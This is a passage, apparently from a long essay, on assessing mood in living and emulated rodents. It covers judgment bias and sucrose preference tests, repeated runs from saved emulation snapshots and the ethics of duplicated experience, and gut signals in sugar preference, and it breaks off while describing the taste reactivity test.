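The published effects could understate how well the test separates moods. The studies compared treated with untreated animals, and some treated animals may have been in a normal mood. If only half of the stressed animals were in a low mood, a group difference of 0.3 would correspond to a difference of about 0.6 between low and normal moods. Even with a difference of 0.6, a positive result would raise the probability of a low mood to only about 38 percent.

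A second positive result would raise the 35 percent to 54 percent if the errors in the two tests were independent, but they probably aren't. A rat that tested positive the first time because it is cautious by temperament will probably test positive again for the same reason.

Comparing the animal with its own baseline can avoid this, but the benefit depends on how closely its scores agree from one occasion to the next. With a correlation of 0.9, the same shift of half a standard deviation in every animal, and the same 10 percent false-alarm rate, the test catches about 44 percent of low moods, and a positive result raises the probability of low mood to 52 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, a baseline doesn't help. Below that, it makes the test worse, because subtracting one noisy score from another adds more noise than it removes.

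Short tests make a high correlation unlikely. With six ambiguous trials, as in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the score of a rat that stays half the time on average has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The rat could easily stay on two trials one week and four the next without any change in mood. With 100 trials, the standard error falls to 5 points, but a rat that hears the same ambiguous tone 100 times may learn what it leads to, and then the tone is no longer ambiguous.

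## Repeating the judgment bias test from a saved state

In most judgment bias tests, an animal gets nothing for responding to an ambiguous cue. Because correct responses to the good cue earned food in training, the animal notices that the food is missing and may soon learn that the ambiguous cue means "no food". Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016), in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, call this loss of ambiguity. An animal that has learned this will look more pessimistic, whatever its mood. The operator of an emulation can avoid the problem by saving the emulation's state, presenting one ambiguous cue, and then restoring the saved state, in which the emulation has never encountered that cue.

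### Repeated testing in living animals

In *The effect of repeated testing on judgement biases in sheep*, Doyle, Vidal and colleagues (2010) trained 15 sheep to expect feed at one location and a dog at another, then tested them over three weeks at nine locations in between. Nothing else in the sheep's lives changed, but they approached the in-between locations less and less (p = 0.001).

Wilson, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of repeated testing on judgement bias in domestic dogs*, found the same in 15 dogs. The bowl always held food on one side of the room and was always empty on the other. Each dog took up to five test sessions, usually a week apart. Each session included three trials with an empty bowl at each of three positions between the two sides. The table shows how often the dogs failed to reach the bowl at these in-between positions within 30 seconds.

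| Session | Near the empty side | Middle | Near the food side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 40% | 27% | 13% |
| 3 | 62% | 47% | 29% |
| 4 | 55% | 40% | 29% |
| 5 | 74% | 48% | 40% |

The dogs had not lost interest in food. They reached the full bowl in an average of 3.3 seconds in the first session and 2.5 seconds in the fifth. The usual check for loss of appetite is whether responses to the good cue are normal, so it would not have revealed the problem, and a tester would have concluded that the dogs were becoming gloomier.

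*Developing a feasible and sensitive judgement bias task in dairy cows* gives two conditions for such a test to be repeatable. The group must respond about equally fast each time, and individuals must keep their order from most to least optimistic. The dogs clearly failed the first condition. For the second, Wilson and colleagues calculated intraclass correlations, which measure how closely one individual's scores agree (1 is perfect agreement). Over five sessions, these were 0.01 near the empty side, 0.33 in the middle and 0.24 near the food side. The method counts the general slowing as disagreement, so the dogs may have kept their order better than these figures suggest.

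Learning can also produce a false difference between groups. Roelofs and colleagues point out that mild stress may speed up learning. Stressed sheep could therefore look more pessimistic than unstressed sheep just because they found out sooner that the middle bucket was empty.

Researchers have several partial remedies for animals learning that ambiguous cues go unrewarded. One is to leave some of the trained cues unrewarded too, so that unrewarded trials are not unusual. In *Opposite Effects of Early-Life Competition and Developmental Telomere Attrition on Cognitive Biases*, starlings that flipped lids to find worms had a session in which half of the good cues hid no worm and half of the bad cues hid no foul-tasting one. This is meant to slow the learning, but it can also lower the animal's expectations. Another remedy is to use fewer ambiguous cues. Roelofs and colleagues describe sheep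 that saw only one ambiguous cue in each of three sessions and kept approaching, but three responses are too few to judge an individual sheep.

Rewarding the ambiguous cue keeps animals responding, but they may then learn that it means food. Jones and colleagues randomized the outcome for half of their rats, so that staying in the trough after the ambiguous tone brought a pellet half the time and a puff of air the other half. These rats stayed after that tone less often than rats that got nothing for staying (p = 0.004). Jones and colleagues suggest that trained rats rarely got the puff any more, so it surprised them and taught them to avoid the tone. The two groups had also been trained differently, which may have contributed to the difference.

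Jones and colleagues played the ambiguous tone six times in each weekly test and found no drift in how the rats responded to it (p = 0.95). A few ambiguous tones a week may therefore be safe in rats. But at six a week, collecting 100 responses would take about four months, and the rat's mood could change several times in that period.

### One ambiguous cue per run

A snapshot is a saved complete state of an emulation, and a restored run is one period of running the emulation from it. The procedure has five steps:

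1. The operator trains the emulation once on the two trained cues.
2. Just before a trial, the operator saves a snapshot of the brain, the body and the surroundings.
3. The operator restores the snapshot, plays one ambiguous tone and records the choice.
4. Once the animal has chosen, the operator stops the run and either deletes it or archives it.
5. The operator restores the same snapshot with new random numbers and repeats the trial as many times as needed.

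Meanwhile the original emulation, or main line, goes on living in its enclosure and never hears an ambiguous tone.

The animal starts each run with no memory of the others, so an ambiguous tone is new to it every time. The operator can test three ambiguous tones from the same snapshot without one affecting the next, and check the trained tones in separate runs. Each run stops when the animal chooses, so it never learns that the ambiguous tone brings nothing. If the bad cue predicts a puff of air, the operator can run the test without delivering any puffs, although training would still require some.

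A snapshot captures a single moment, so if a noise has just startled the rat, all 100 runs will begin with a startled rat. Ten runs from each of ten snapshots taken across an emulated day are a better guide to mood than 100 runs from one snapshot.

### Following mood over time

A snapshot preserves the animal's mood at the moment of saving, so restoring a day 1 snapshot on day 30 measures the day 1 mood again. The operator also can't continue a tested run and retest it later, because that animal has already heard an ambiguous tone. To follow mood over time, the operator needs to save new snapshots from the main line, for example one set every emulated week.

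The animal on the main line has to remember its training. *Balancing consistency and flexibility* tested rats repeatedly and gave them two days of refresher training before the second and third tests. An operator could give the refresher to a single copy, save a new snapshot of that copy, and start all the test runs from there. This keeps the main line free of extra training, but with the three-day time constant assumed earlier, about half of a low mood would fade during the refresher if nothing else went wrong. Short, regular sessions with the trained cues on the main line are probably better, even though they become part of the animal's life.

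### Random seeds and noise

Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If two runs start from the same snapshot with the same seed and the same tone, a deterministic computer will produce the same choice in both, so a hundred such runs provide no more information than one.

In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated 31,346 neurons of rat cortex, saved the state, and resumed it twice with different random seeds. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the neurons' voltages in the two runs had passed half its eventual maximum. The main source of noise was the synapses, which often fail to release transmitter when a neuron fires. When the team held the noise fixed and added one extra spike in one neuron, the runs still diverged, but more slowly. *Slow diffusive dynamics in a chaotic balanced neural network*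 reports a similar result for a simpler model. If an emulation has no built-in noise, its operator could therefore get varied runs by making a different tiny change at the start of each.

Runs whose spikes diverge can still end in the same choice. In the same cortex model, sensory input briefly made spike times reliable to the millisecond, despite the noise. If an emulation makes the same choice in all 100 runs, its preference at that tone may be strong, and the operator should try a tone closer to the other trained cue.

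The amount of noise also affects how often the rat stays. In the earlier example, staying at the middle tone was worth 0.5 to an ordinary rat and −0.5 to a gloomier one. Suppose normally distributed noise shifts this value in each run, and the rat stays whenever the result is above zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the ordinary rat stays in 84 percent of runs and the gloomier one in 16 percent. If the standard deviation is 2, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. A change in the noise setting could therefore look like a change in mood, and too much noise could hide a real change in mood.

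The right noise setting is uncertain. Nolte and colleagues cite a release probability of about 50 percent for one type of cortical synapse in brain slices, but an estimate of about 10 percent for the same synapses in a living brain. The operator should choose the noise settings before testing, ideally so that the emulation responds to the trained cues as consistently as living rats do, and then keep them fixed.

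Noise can also affect the fitting of an emulation. *Adolescent maturation of cortical excitation-inhibition ratio based on individualized biophysical network modeling* describes fitting a brain model to each person and estimating the balance of excitation and inhibition in each region. When the researchers kept the fitted models and changed only the noise sequence, the estimates agreed well (an average intraclass correlation of 0.81). When they repeated the fitting with a different sequence, agreement fell to 0.47. If an emulation's builders fit it in a similar way, some of its apparent temperament may come from the random numbers they used. Comparing restored runs would not reveal this, because they all share the same fit.

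### What 100 runs can establish

For an emulation that stays about half the time, 100 runs give a standard error of 5 percentage points, the same as 100 trials with a living rat. The runs precisely measure how often this emulation stays when started from this state, but they are a sample of only one for conclusions about rats in general.

The precision is useful for checking whether this emulation has changed. Comparing 100 runs from an early snapshot with 100 from a later one gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 20 percentage points. With six trials on each occasion, the shift would have to be about 80 points for the same chance of detection. But extra runs cannot correct a fault that all of them share, such as a badly modeled ear, or make the test more valid.

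To learn about a population, the operator needs more individuals. Suppose ten emulations, each from a different rat's brain, have 100 runs each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.3, meaning that 30 percent of the variation in responses comes from lasting differences between individuals. The number of independent observations this is worth is

total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per individual − 1) × intraclass correlation) = 1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 33.

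If the average response rate is about 50 percent, its standard error is about 9 percentage points. Someone who treated the 1,000 runs as 1,000 rats would report a standard error of 1.6 points and could easily mistake chance variation for a real effect.

| Runs for each of ten individuals | Total runs | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 20 | 200 | 30 |
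| 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

Increasing the runs per individual from 20 to 100 adds 800 runs but only the equivalent of three independent observations. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 100 individuals would make them equivalent to about 270 independent observations. Ten copies of one scanned brain, raised separately, would not count as ten individuals here, because they would share whatever was unusual about the scanned rat.

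### Whether repeated runs multiply experience

If emulations feel nothing, extra runs use only computing time. If they can feel, 100 runs from a snapshot saved in a low mood might mean 100 episodes of low mood, though philosophers disagree about whether to count each run separately.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. He defends the first answer, which he calls Duplication, against the second, which he calls Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so pain would be no reason to avoid making the copy. Bostrom finds this implausible. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state already exists somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause any pain or pleasure.

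His other main argument is that we could learn little from our measurements if identical experiences counted only once. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation and get a wrong answer. We can still trust our own reading because correct readings are much more common than wrong ones, but they would no longer be more common if we counted experiences that way.

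In a 2008 mailing-list discussion, a contributor named Bruno called the argument from infinite universes wishful thinking, since an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. Bostrom offers a partial answer, suggesting that the question's meaning depends partly on what it implies for ethics and evidence, so these implications are relevant to answering it.

Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, defends a form of Unification. He imagines you and an exact duplicate lying side by side while someone swaps your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. He concludes that one person was in both places all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, however we describe the swap.

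*Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) describes a harder case for Duplication, a computer that performs every computation twice for reliability. It seems odd that an engineer's choice of backup should double the number of minds. On Bostrom's view, there is one experience if the duplicated parts keep merging their outputs, and two if there are two complete computations that could each continue differently when given different inputs. An operator who accepts this should count a fully separate backup process as another run.

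Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, raises a different possibility, that repeated experiences are distinct but their value doesn't simply add up. He compares emulating one person's good life many times with emulating many different people. "Replication futility" is the view that the repeats add no value, and the weaker "replication inferiority" is the view that they add less than different lives would. Kent finds the weaker view hard to resist. He also argues that tiny differences between copies should hardly matter, and sees little reason to care whether copies run at the same time or one after another.

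Kent's examples are lives worth living, and his conclusion is less convincing for suffering. Someone who thinks a second identical happy life adds little may still think a second identical hour of misery is just as bad as the first.

| View | 100 runs with the same seed | 100 runs with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Count as 100 | Count as 100 |
| Unification | Count as 1 | Count as up to 100 |
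| Replication futility | Count as 1 | Count as slightly more than 1 |
| Replication inferiority | Count as fewer than 100 | Count as fewer than 100 |

Unification offers the operator limited help because it merges only identical experiences. The only runs it clearly discounts are those that share a seed, and these are useless for the test. Runs with different seeds diverge within milliseconds. It is unclear whether a few different spikes make a different experience, but if the rat stays in one run and leaves in another, their experiences surely differ by the time they act.

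### Whether ending a run is a harm

According to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), deleting an emulated brain when other copies exist seems at worst like damaging property, because someone can restore it from backup. This is plausible for a run that lasted five seconds, because the backup lacks only those five seconds and the loss resembles a very brief amnesia. Kent discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's related view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and that a person with two continuing duplicates has lost little or nothing.

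The argument weakens as a run gets longer. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) discusses two copies of a person whose experiences after copying differ only in whether they saw a 0 or a 1, and suggests that even this difference would subtly change their moods and behavior. After several weeks, a restored run would have a history that no backup contains, and deleting it would be closer to killing an animal. If ending even a short run deprives the animal of a future, each run adds another such loss, unless the operator archives the run's final state and might actually resume it.

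Archiving only the snapshot, the seed and the cue takes much less storage, and on a deterministic computer those three are enough to recreate the run exactly, which is useful for checking a surprising result. If Duplication is true, though, recreating a run also makes the animal go through it again.

### Choosing the number of runs

An operator who is unsure which view is right should plan mostly as if Duplication were true. If 100 runs are equally likely to count as 100 or as one, the expected count is about 50, so the uncertainty only halves the expected harm.

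On Duplication, the total time matters as well as the number of runs. A hundred runs of five seconds add about eight emulated minutes of the animal's current mood, while the main line spends 1,440 minutes in that mood every day. If the test lets the operator end a low mood even ten minutes sooner, the runs reduce the total time spent in it. A hundred runs of an hour each would add more than four days. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging the treatment of virtual animals. By analogy with a living rat, playing the emulation an unfamiliar tone for a few seconds is a very mild procedure.

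The number of runs should also depend on the size of the change the operator needs to detect. Suppose an emulation gave the optimistic response in 70 percent of runs when conditions were good. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection, 17 runs are enough to detect a fall to 40 percent, but a fall to 60 percent requires about 140. Both figures assume that the operator knows the 70 percent rate accurately, and measuring it may take several hundred runs. Those runs can all start from snapshots saved while the animal was doing well, so even on Duplication they should add little suffering.

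## The sucrose preference test and the simulated gut

The sucrose preference test checks for anhedonia and requires much less training than a judgment bias test, because rats and mice like sugar without being taught. The experimenter offers an animal weak sugar solution and plain water and measures how much it drinks of each. If it stops favoring the sugar, it may be getting less pleasure from it, or it may be thirsty, underweight or bored with the taste. An emulated animal could also show no preference for sugar because the emulation doesn't include a gut.

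### Two bottles and a ratio

*Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* traces the test to Katz, who found that stressed rats drank less of a sweet solution. Paul Willner and his colleagues later added the bottle of plain water. *Resilience and Vulnerability to Stress-Induced Anhedonia* describes a careful version for mice. A day before their first test, the mice drink a stronger sugar solution for two hours to get used to the taste. The test starts when the lights go out and lasts eight hours. The experimenter weighs both bottles before and after, and swaps their positions halfway through in case a mouse prefers one side of the cage. The mice have food and water as usual until the test begins. The score is

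sucrose preference = 100 × sucrose solution drunk ÷ (sucrose solution drunk + water drunk)

An animal that drinks equally from both bottles scores 50 percent. Dividing by total intake corrects for how much the animal drinks overall, but it also hides some changes, as these invented figures show.

| Rat | Sucrose solution | Water | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before stress | 40 ml | 10 ml | 80% |
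| Drinks half as much of both | 20 ml | 5 ml | 80% |
| Drinks half as much sucrose only | 20 ml | 10 ml | 67% |
| Drinks the same sucrose but more water | 40 ml | 40 ml | 50% |

In the second row, the rat drinks half as much sugar as before but its score does not change, while in the last row it drinks as much as before but its score suggests severe anhedonia. An operator should therefore record both volumes as well as the ratio. *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior* (Markov, 2022) reports that living rats also vary in how much they drink, and that some can take more than twice as much of a 1 percent solution as others with no difference in preference.

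### The chronic mild stress protocol

Most of the evidence for the test comes from rats that experimenters have stressed for weeks. Katz's 1982 procedure used electric shocks, swims in cold water and heat of 40°C. In 1987 Willner and colleagues replaced it with chronic mild stress. According to Markov, their stressors included periods without food or water, a tilted or soiled cage, lights left on, flashing lights, white noise, a cold room, strange smells and an unfamiliar cage mate. The experimenters varied these unpredictably so the rats could not get used to them. If mood depends on surprises, this variation would also keep the rats' expectations from catching up with their conditions.

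Over several weeks the rats drank less sucrose and preferred it less. Antidepressants reversed the change only when given for weeks. No single stressor was necessary, and none was enough on its own to keep intake down for more than four weeks.

The name "chronic mild stress" now covers a wide range of treatments. In *Chronic mild stress paradigm as a rat model of depression*, Strekalova, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared 31 studies, most of them widely cited. They counted 27 different stressors, with 5 to 14 in each protocol. Some of the studies used stressors that are not mild, such as electric shock or hours of restraint.

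### Whether other laboratories get the same result

Willner's own group had trouble repeating the effect after moving to another university. To find out how common this was, Willner sent a questionnaire to 170 laboratories that had published work with the procedure (*Reliability of the chronic mild stress model of depression*, 2016). Of the 71 that replied, 53 (75 percent) said that it worked reliably, and another 15 said that it usually worked or that it worked on measures other than sucrose. The other three said that they did not see the expected effects, and two of those had stressed their animals for only 10 or 14 days.

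Willner concludes that the procedure is fairly robust. However, the survey could not reach laboratories that had tried it, failed and published nothing, which are the ones most likely to have answered differently. The 99 laboratories that did not reply may also have had worse results. Two laboratories that could not reliably reduce sucrose drinking said they had once employed someone who could, but they could not explain the difference.

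Berrio, Hestehave and Kalliokoski (2024), in *Reliability of sucrose preference testing*, reviewed published studies of rats that had gone without food or water for at most six hours before the test. This limit excluded most of the literature, since nearly three-quarters of the studies they screened had deprived the animals for more than 12 hours. In the 171 experiments that compared stressed rats with unstressed ones, the stressed rats consumed less of the sweet solution, by 1.44 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 1.27 to 1.61). In 12 other experiments, antidepressants raised consumption in stressed rats by 1.85 standard deviations.

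An effect of 1.44 is at least five times the average effect of better or worse conditions on judgment bias. If that figure were accurate and every stressed rat were in a low mood, a cut-off that 90 percent of unstressed rats pass would identify 56 percent of the stressed ones. Failing to reach it would raise the probability that a rat was in a low mood from 20 percent to 58 percent.

The true figure is probably smaller. Small experiments tended to report larger effects, as one would expect if disappointing results stayed unpublished. Berrio and colleagues say researchers have told them they had trouble getting the expected result. In a sample of 82 of the papers, only 5 percent mentioned blinding, and only 16 percent of all the studies reported swapping the bottles during the test. Results also differed far more than chance would explain. Only 10 of the 183 experiments used females.

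Sucrose preference scores can differ widely between laboratories. Strekalova and colleagues cite some studies in which stressed rats had a preference of 33 to 35 percent and unstressed rats 70 to 75 percent, and others in which stressed rats scored 69 to 75 percent. A score of 72 percent could therefore come from an unstressed rat in one laboratory and a stressed rat in another. A preference well below 50 percent is suspicious, because a rat that merely stopped enjoying sugar should drink equally from both bottles. Strekalova and colleagues think that rats with such low scores were avoiding the solution, perhaps because of a fault in the experiment, such as sugar that picked up a bad taste from chemicals stored nearby.

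Scheggi's reply to Berrio and colleagues, *Still controversial issues on assessing anhedonia in experimental modeling of depression* (2024), accepts their criticisms and adds one about learning. Swapping the bottles prevents a preference for one side from distorting the score, but the animal then has to notice the swap and learn where the sugar is now. A mouse with a poor memory may drink more water after the swap without enjoying sugar any less.

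An emulation removes some of these problems. The operator can measure exactly how much the animal has swallowed, and a virtual bottle doesn't leak. Strekalova and colleagues also advise against repeating the test often, because animals with repeated access to sugar may reach a ceiling that hides changes. Restored runs avoid this, but at eight hours each, 100 runs would add 33 emulated days of experience. Restored runs also can't show that the test detects low mood. Checking this by repeating the stress protocol on an emulation would mean deliberately causing low mood.

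### Body weight, hunger and thirst

Stressed rats often gain less weight than unstressed ones, and smaller rats drink less. Suppose an unstressed rat weighs 400 grams and drinks 12 grams of sucrose solution, while a stressed rat weighs 320 grams and drinks 9.6 grams. The stressed rat has drunk 20 percent less, but both have drunk 30 grams per kilogram of body weight. In some early studies, the effect of stress disappeared when intake was divided by body weight.

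Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect weight explains. Berrio and colleagues found a smaller effect in experiments that corrected intake for weight than in experiments that reported preference, but these were mostly different experiments. In the five that reported both measures for the same rats, the effects were the same. Willner argues against the weight explanation because seven of the eight laboratories that corrected for weight still found the procedure reliable. Preference is a ratio, so a smaller body should not lower it, and weight is therefore a serious problem mainly for raw intake.

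Deprivation can distort both. Experimenters often withhold food and water before the test so that the animals drink enough to measure within an hour. A thirsty rat may drink from the nearest bottle first. If it takes its first 10 ml equally from both bottles and the next 5 ml at its usual preference of 80 percent, 9 of the 15 ml it drinks are sucrose solution, and its score is 60 percent.

Stressed and unstressed rats usually go without food or water for the same time before a test, but the distortion may not cancel out. Many stress protocols also include periods of deprivation, so the stressed rats may start out hungrier or thirstier. Berrio and colleagues added a sample of studies with longer deprivation and found that the difference between the groups was 0.03 standard deviations larger for each extra hour of deprivation and 0.13 larger for each extra week of stress. Five extra hours of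 deprivation therefore went with a slightly larger increase than an extra week of stress. Neither relationship explains much of the variation between experiments, and length of deprivation accounted for only about 3 percent of it.

The direction of the effect is also puzzling because, as Markov points out, hunger should make sugar more pleasant, and some experiments have found that hungry animals drink more of it. Saccharin is sweet but has no calories, so it should help separate pleasure from hunger. Stressed rats did drink less saccharin than unstressed ones, but the difference was less than half as large as with sucrose, and only 14 experiments used saccharin. The smaller difference could mean that much of the sucrose effect is about calories, or that the usual saccharin solution is so attractive that stress barely affects the choice.

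The safest course is to give an emulated rat food and water as usual and record its hunger and thirst signals, if the model has any. A model without these signals can't get hungry, but it may also have no reason to drink.

### How sweet the solution should be

Rats drink more of a sugar solution the stronger it is, up to a concentration of about 8 percent. Above that, they drink less, though they still choose the stronger of two solutions when offered both. If the solution is too sweet, a rat could enjoy it much less than before and still prefer it to water. In Willner's survey, 16 of the 22 rat laboratories with reliable results used a 1 percent solution, while 6 of the 8 with less reliable results used 2 to 5 percent. The survey involved many comparisons, so that difference could be due to chance.

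If the solution is too weak, the rat can't taste it. Published estimates of the weakest solution that rats can tell from water run from 0.08 to 0.5 percent, so researchers have to find the best concentration for each group of animals. *Effects of Serotonin Transporter Genotype and (Un)Predictable Maternal Separation* describes giving rats four solutions, rising from 0.25 to 1 percent, on different days. An operator could instead start all four tests from the same snapshot of an emulation, so that experience with one solution does not affect the next test. The most useful concentration is one the emulation clearly prefers to water but likes less than a slightly sweeter one.

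### Strains and resilient animals

Some animals keep their preference through weeks of stress, and researchers call them resilient. Markov cites one group that found about 70 percent of animals drank less after stress, and another that found only 35 percent did. Strain may explain part of the difference. C57BL/6 mice, for example, seem to withstand stress better than BALB/c mice, though Berrio and colleagues found no clear difference between the two most common kinds of laboratory rat.

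The line between resilient and anhedonic is also arbitrary. *Stress resilience is an active and multifactorial process* classes stressed mice as anhedonic if their sucrose preference is below 70.7 percent, a cut-off based on how much the animals' scores varied. *Mitochondrial CISD1 Modulates Microglial Metabolic Reprogramming to Drive Stress Susceptibility in Mice* uses a cut-off of 75 percent together with a test of social behavior. A mouse that scores 72 percent would be resilient by the first standard but fail the sucrose part of the second.

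A single emulation's own baseline is again a better standard than either cut-off. But a stable score after a bad month could mean either that the emulation has coped well or that it comes from an animal whose low moods never showed in its sucrose preference.

### Depressed people and sweet taste

Depressed people mostly don't enjoy sweet tastes less than healthy people do, though we might expect them to if rats drink less sugar because they are in a state like human depression. Markov reviews studies in which people tasted sugar solutions and finds that depressed patients preferred them as much as healthy people did. Depressive symptoms did not correlate with responses to sweet substances either. In one study, depressed patients tended to find strong solutions more pleasant than healthy people did. People under chronic stress often eat more sweet or fatty food, and depressed people eat more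 chocolate.

Researchers infer from the sucrose preference test that a rat has lost pleasure in the taste of sucrose, but people with depression usually find that taste as pleasant as other people do. This mismatch weakens both the face validity and the construct validity of the test.

One defense of the test is that people in these studies sip a solution and rate it, while rats decide over several hours how often to return to a bottle. Depression could reduce the motivation to return without changing the taste. Another defense is that only 37 percent of depressed patients have anhedonia, by one estimate that Markov cites, so studies of depressed people in general could miss a change in how sweetness tastes to those patients. Scheggi, however, cites a study that found no change in sweet taste even in anhedonic patients. And if the rats lose motivation rather than pleasure, the test isn't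 measuring pleasure, and tests that separate liking, wanting and effort would be more informative.

A drop in an emulated rat's sucrose preference is still worth investigating, because stress produces such drops in many living rats. The drop is evidence that the emulation has changed the way a stressed rat does, but much weaker evidence that it has something like human depression.

### Reward from the gut

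Taste is only part of why animals drink sugar. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes mice that couldn't taste sweetness because they lacked a gene called Trpm5. On alternate days the mice received sucrose on one side and sucralose, a sweetener without calories, on the other. Afterward, two control groups favored the side where the sucrose had been, with average preferences of 70 and 79 percent. Since they couldn't taste the sweetness of either, they must have learned the difference from something that happened after swallowing. Mice that also lacked a certain group of neurons in the hypothalamus showed no preference (50 percent), although the difference from one of the control groups was not statistically significant.

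Researchers have also looked for the route from gut to brain. *Learning of food preferences* describes work by Tan and colleagues in which ordinary mice chose for 48 hours between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but strongly preferred glucose by the end. Glucose in the intestine also activated a group of neurons in the brainstem. The vagus nerve carries signals between the internal organs and the brain, and cutting it in the neck blocked this response. According to *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, silencing either the vagal neurons or the brainstem neurons prevented mice from developing a preference for sugar, but they were still attracted to sweet tastes. The brain therefore seems to use separate circuits for inborn attraction to sweetness and learned preference for sugar.

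Later studies identified parts of this pathway. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced the preference to neuropod cells in the gut. These cells form synapses with the vagus nerve, so the signal can travel quickly. Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, found that glucose in the intestine activates neurons and astrocytes in the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine. The signal depends on SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose into the cells lining the gut.

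The gut does not seem to detect calories. One sugar that the body can't use for energy also activates the vagal neurons. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, mice came to prefer fat to a sugar solution with the same number of calories. A modeler who counted only the calories an emulated mouse swallowed would therefore get some of its preferences wrong.

The role of the vagus is still disputed. *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals whose vagus had been cut below the diaphragm still learned to prefer flavors paired with glucose. Glucose may have a second route to the brain, perhaps through the blood, or the two kinds of experiment may involve different kinds of learning. Nearly all of the evidence comes from rodents. A 2026 review, *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, cautions that this evidence does not establish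 that the same mechanisms determine children's food choices.

The gut's contribution to an ordinary sucrose preference test is also unclear. Tan and colleagues used a glucose solution of about 11 percent, but the usual test solution contains 1 percent sucrose. Mice without working sweet receptors prefer sugar mainly at high concentrations, according to *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs*, so the preference at 1 percent may depend mostly on taste.

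### How a missing gut can look like anhedonia

Suppose a living mouse starts with a 65 percent preference for a rich sugar solution and reaches 90 percent over two days as its gut responds to the sugar. An emulated mouse with a good model of taste but no gut might start at 65 percent and stay there. It would look anhedonic compared with the living mouse, even though its brain might respond normally to the missing gut signal.

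A similar error can occur if the simulated body never absorbs water. Swallowed water eventually relieves a living animal's thirst, but the emulation may stay thirsty and keep drinking from both bottles, which pushes its preference toward 50 percent. Without a stomach that fills up, an emulated rat might also keep drinking sugar water long after a living one would have stopped, and its high intake could conceal a loss of interest.

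### Three ways to test an emulated animal

The most complete solution is to model the gut and vagus. The model would need a stomach that fills and empties, an intestine that detects and absorbs sugar, neuropod cells, the vagal neurons, and the effects of glucose and hormones in the blood. The operator could then run the usual two-bottle test and compare the result with decades of rodent data. But an error in any part could change the score, and a modeler can't be sure which parts are sufficient because the role of the vagus is disputed.

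A simpler option is to replay recorded gut signals. Researchers would record vagal activity in a living animal after it drank sucrose, and again after it drank water. They would then feed the matching recording into the emulation's vagal neurons whenever the emulation drank. The signals would have to match when and how much the emulation drank, or it could not learn which bottle caused them. This method tests whether the brain model can learn from a normal gut signal. It can't show how the emulation's hunger or stress would change that signal, and it leaves out any signals that reach the brain through the blood.

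The third option avoids digestion. In a brief-access test, the animal can lick a spout for only a few seconds at a time, and the experimenter counts its licks for water and for solutions of different strengths. The animal doesn't have time to learn from what happens in its gut, so the result depends mainly on taste. An emulation would need only taste, a tongue that can lick and some motivation to lick. If the operator restores the same snapshot before each solution, the animal can't fill up or get used to the taste over repeated trials.

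| Method | What it measures | Main risk | Time at one-hundredth of real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working gut and vagus, two bottles for 8 hours | Taste, learned preference and appetite together | A fault in the gut model looks like anhedonia | 33 days |
| Replayed gut signals, two bottles for 48 hours | Taste, and learning from a normal gut signal | Signals don't reflect the emulation's own state | 200 days |
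| Brief access, ten trials of 10 seconds | Immediate attraction to sweetness | Misses learned preference for sugar | Under 3 hours |

Combining the methods can help show why a score is low. If the emulation licks eagerly for a sweetener in the brief test but doesn't come to prefer sugar to the sweetener over 48 emulated hours, the simulated gut is the most likely cause. The operator can test this by replaying gut signals. If the emulation then develops a preference for sugar, its brain can use the signals and the simulated gut was not providing them. If the emulation shows no interest in sweetness even in the brief test, the gut can't be the cause. The operator should then check whether the taste neurons respond and whether the emulation has ever liked sweetness.

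Brief-access testing is the most practical method for early emulations, but it is also the closest to the sweet taste tests that depressed people usually pass. An emulated rat in a low mood could still lick as eagerly as ever. A normal result would show that its taste and licking work, but would be only weak evidence that it was not in a low mood.

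## Measuring liking, wanting and effort separately

Liking is the pleasure a reward gives when received, and wanting is the motivation to obtain it. A rat that licks eagerly at a sugar spout in front of it may still not cross the cage to reach one. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argue that liking and wanting depend on different brain systems and that one can change without the other. They also hold that neither has to be conscious. Choosing, drinking and lever pressing all depend on wanting, so they reveal liking only if the two rise and fall together. To separate them, researchers need a measure of liking that doesn't require the animal to seek anything.

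### Scoring reactions to taste

Grill (2014), in *Oral-Facial Reactivity to Gustatory Stimuli*, recalls developing such a measure with Ralph Norgren in the 1970s, for brain-damaged rats that would no longer approach food. In the version Berridge and Robinson used, the taste reactivity test has four steps:

1. A surgeon implants a thin tube that opens inside the rat's mouth.
2. The experimenter puts the rat in a transparent box with a mirror below it, waits five minutes, and sends 1 ml of solution through the tube over one minute while a camera records the rat's face.
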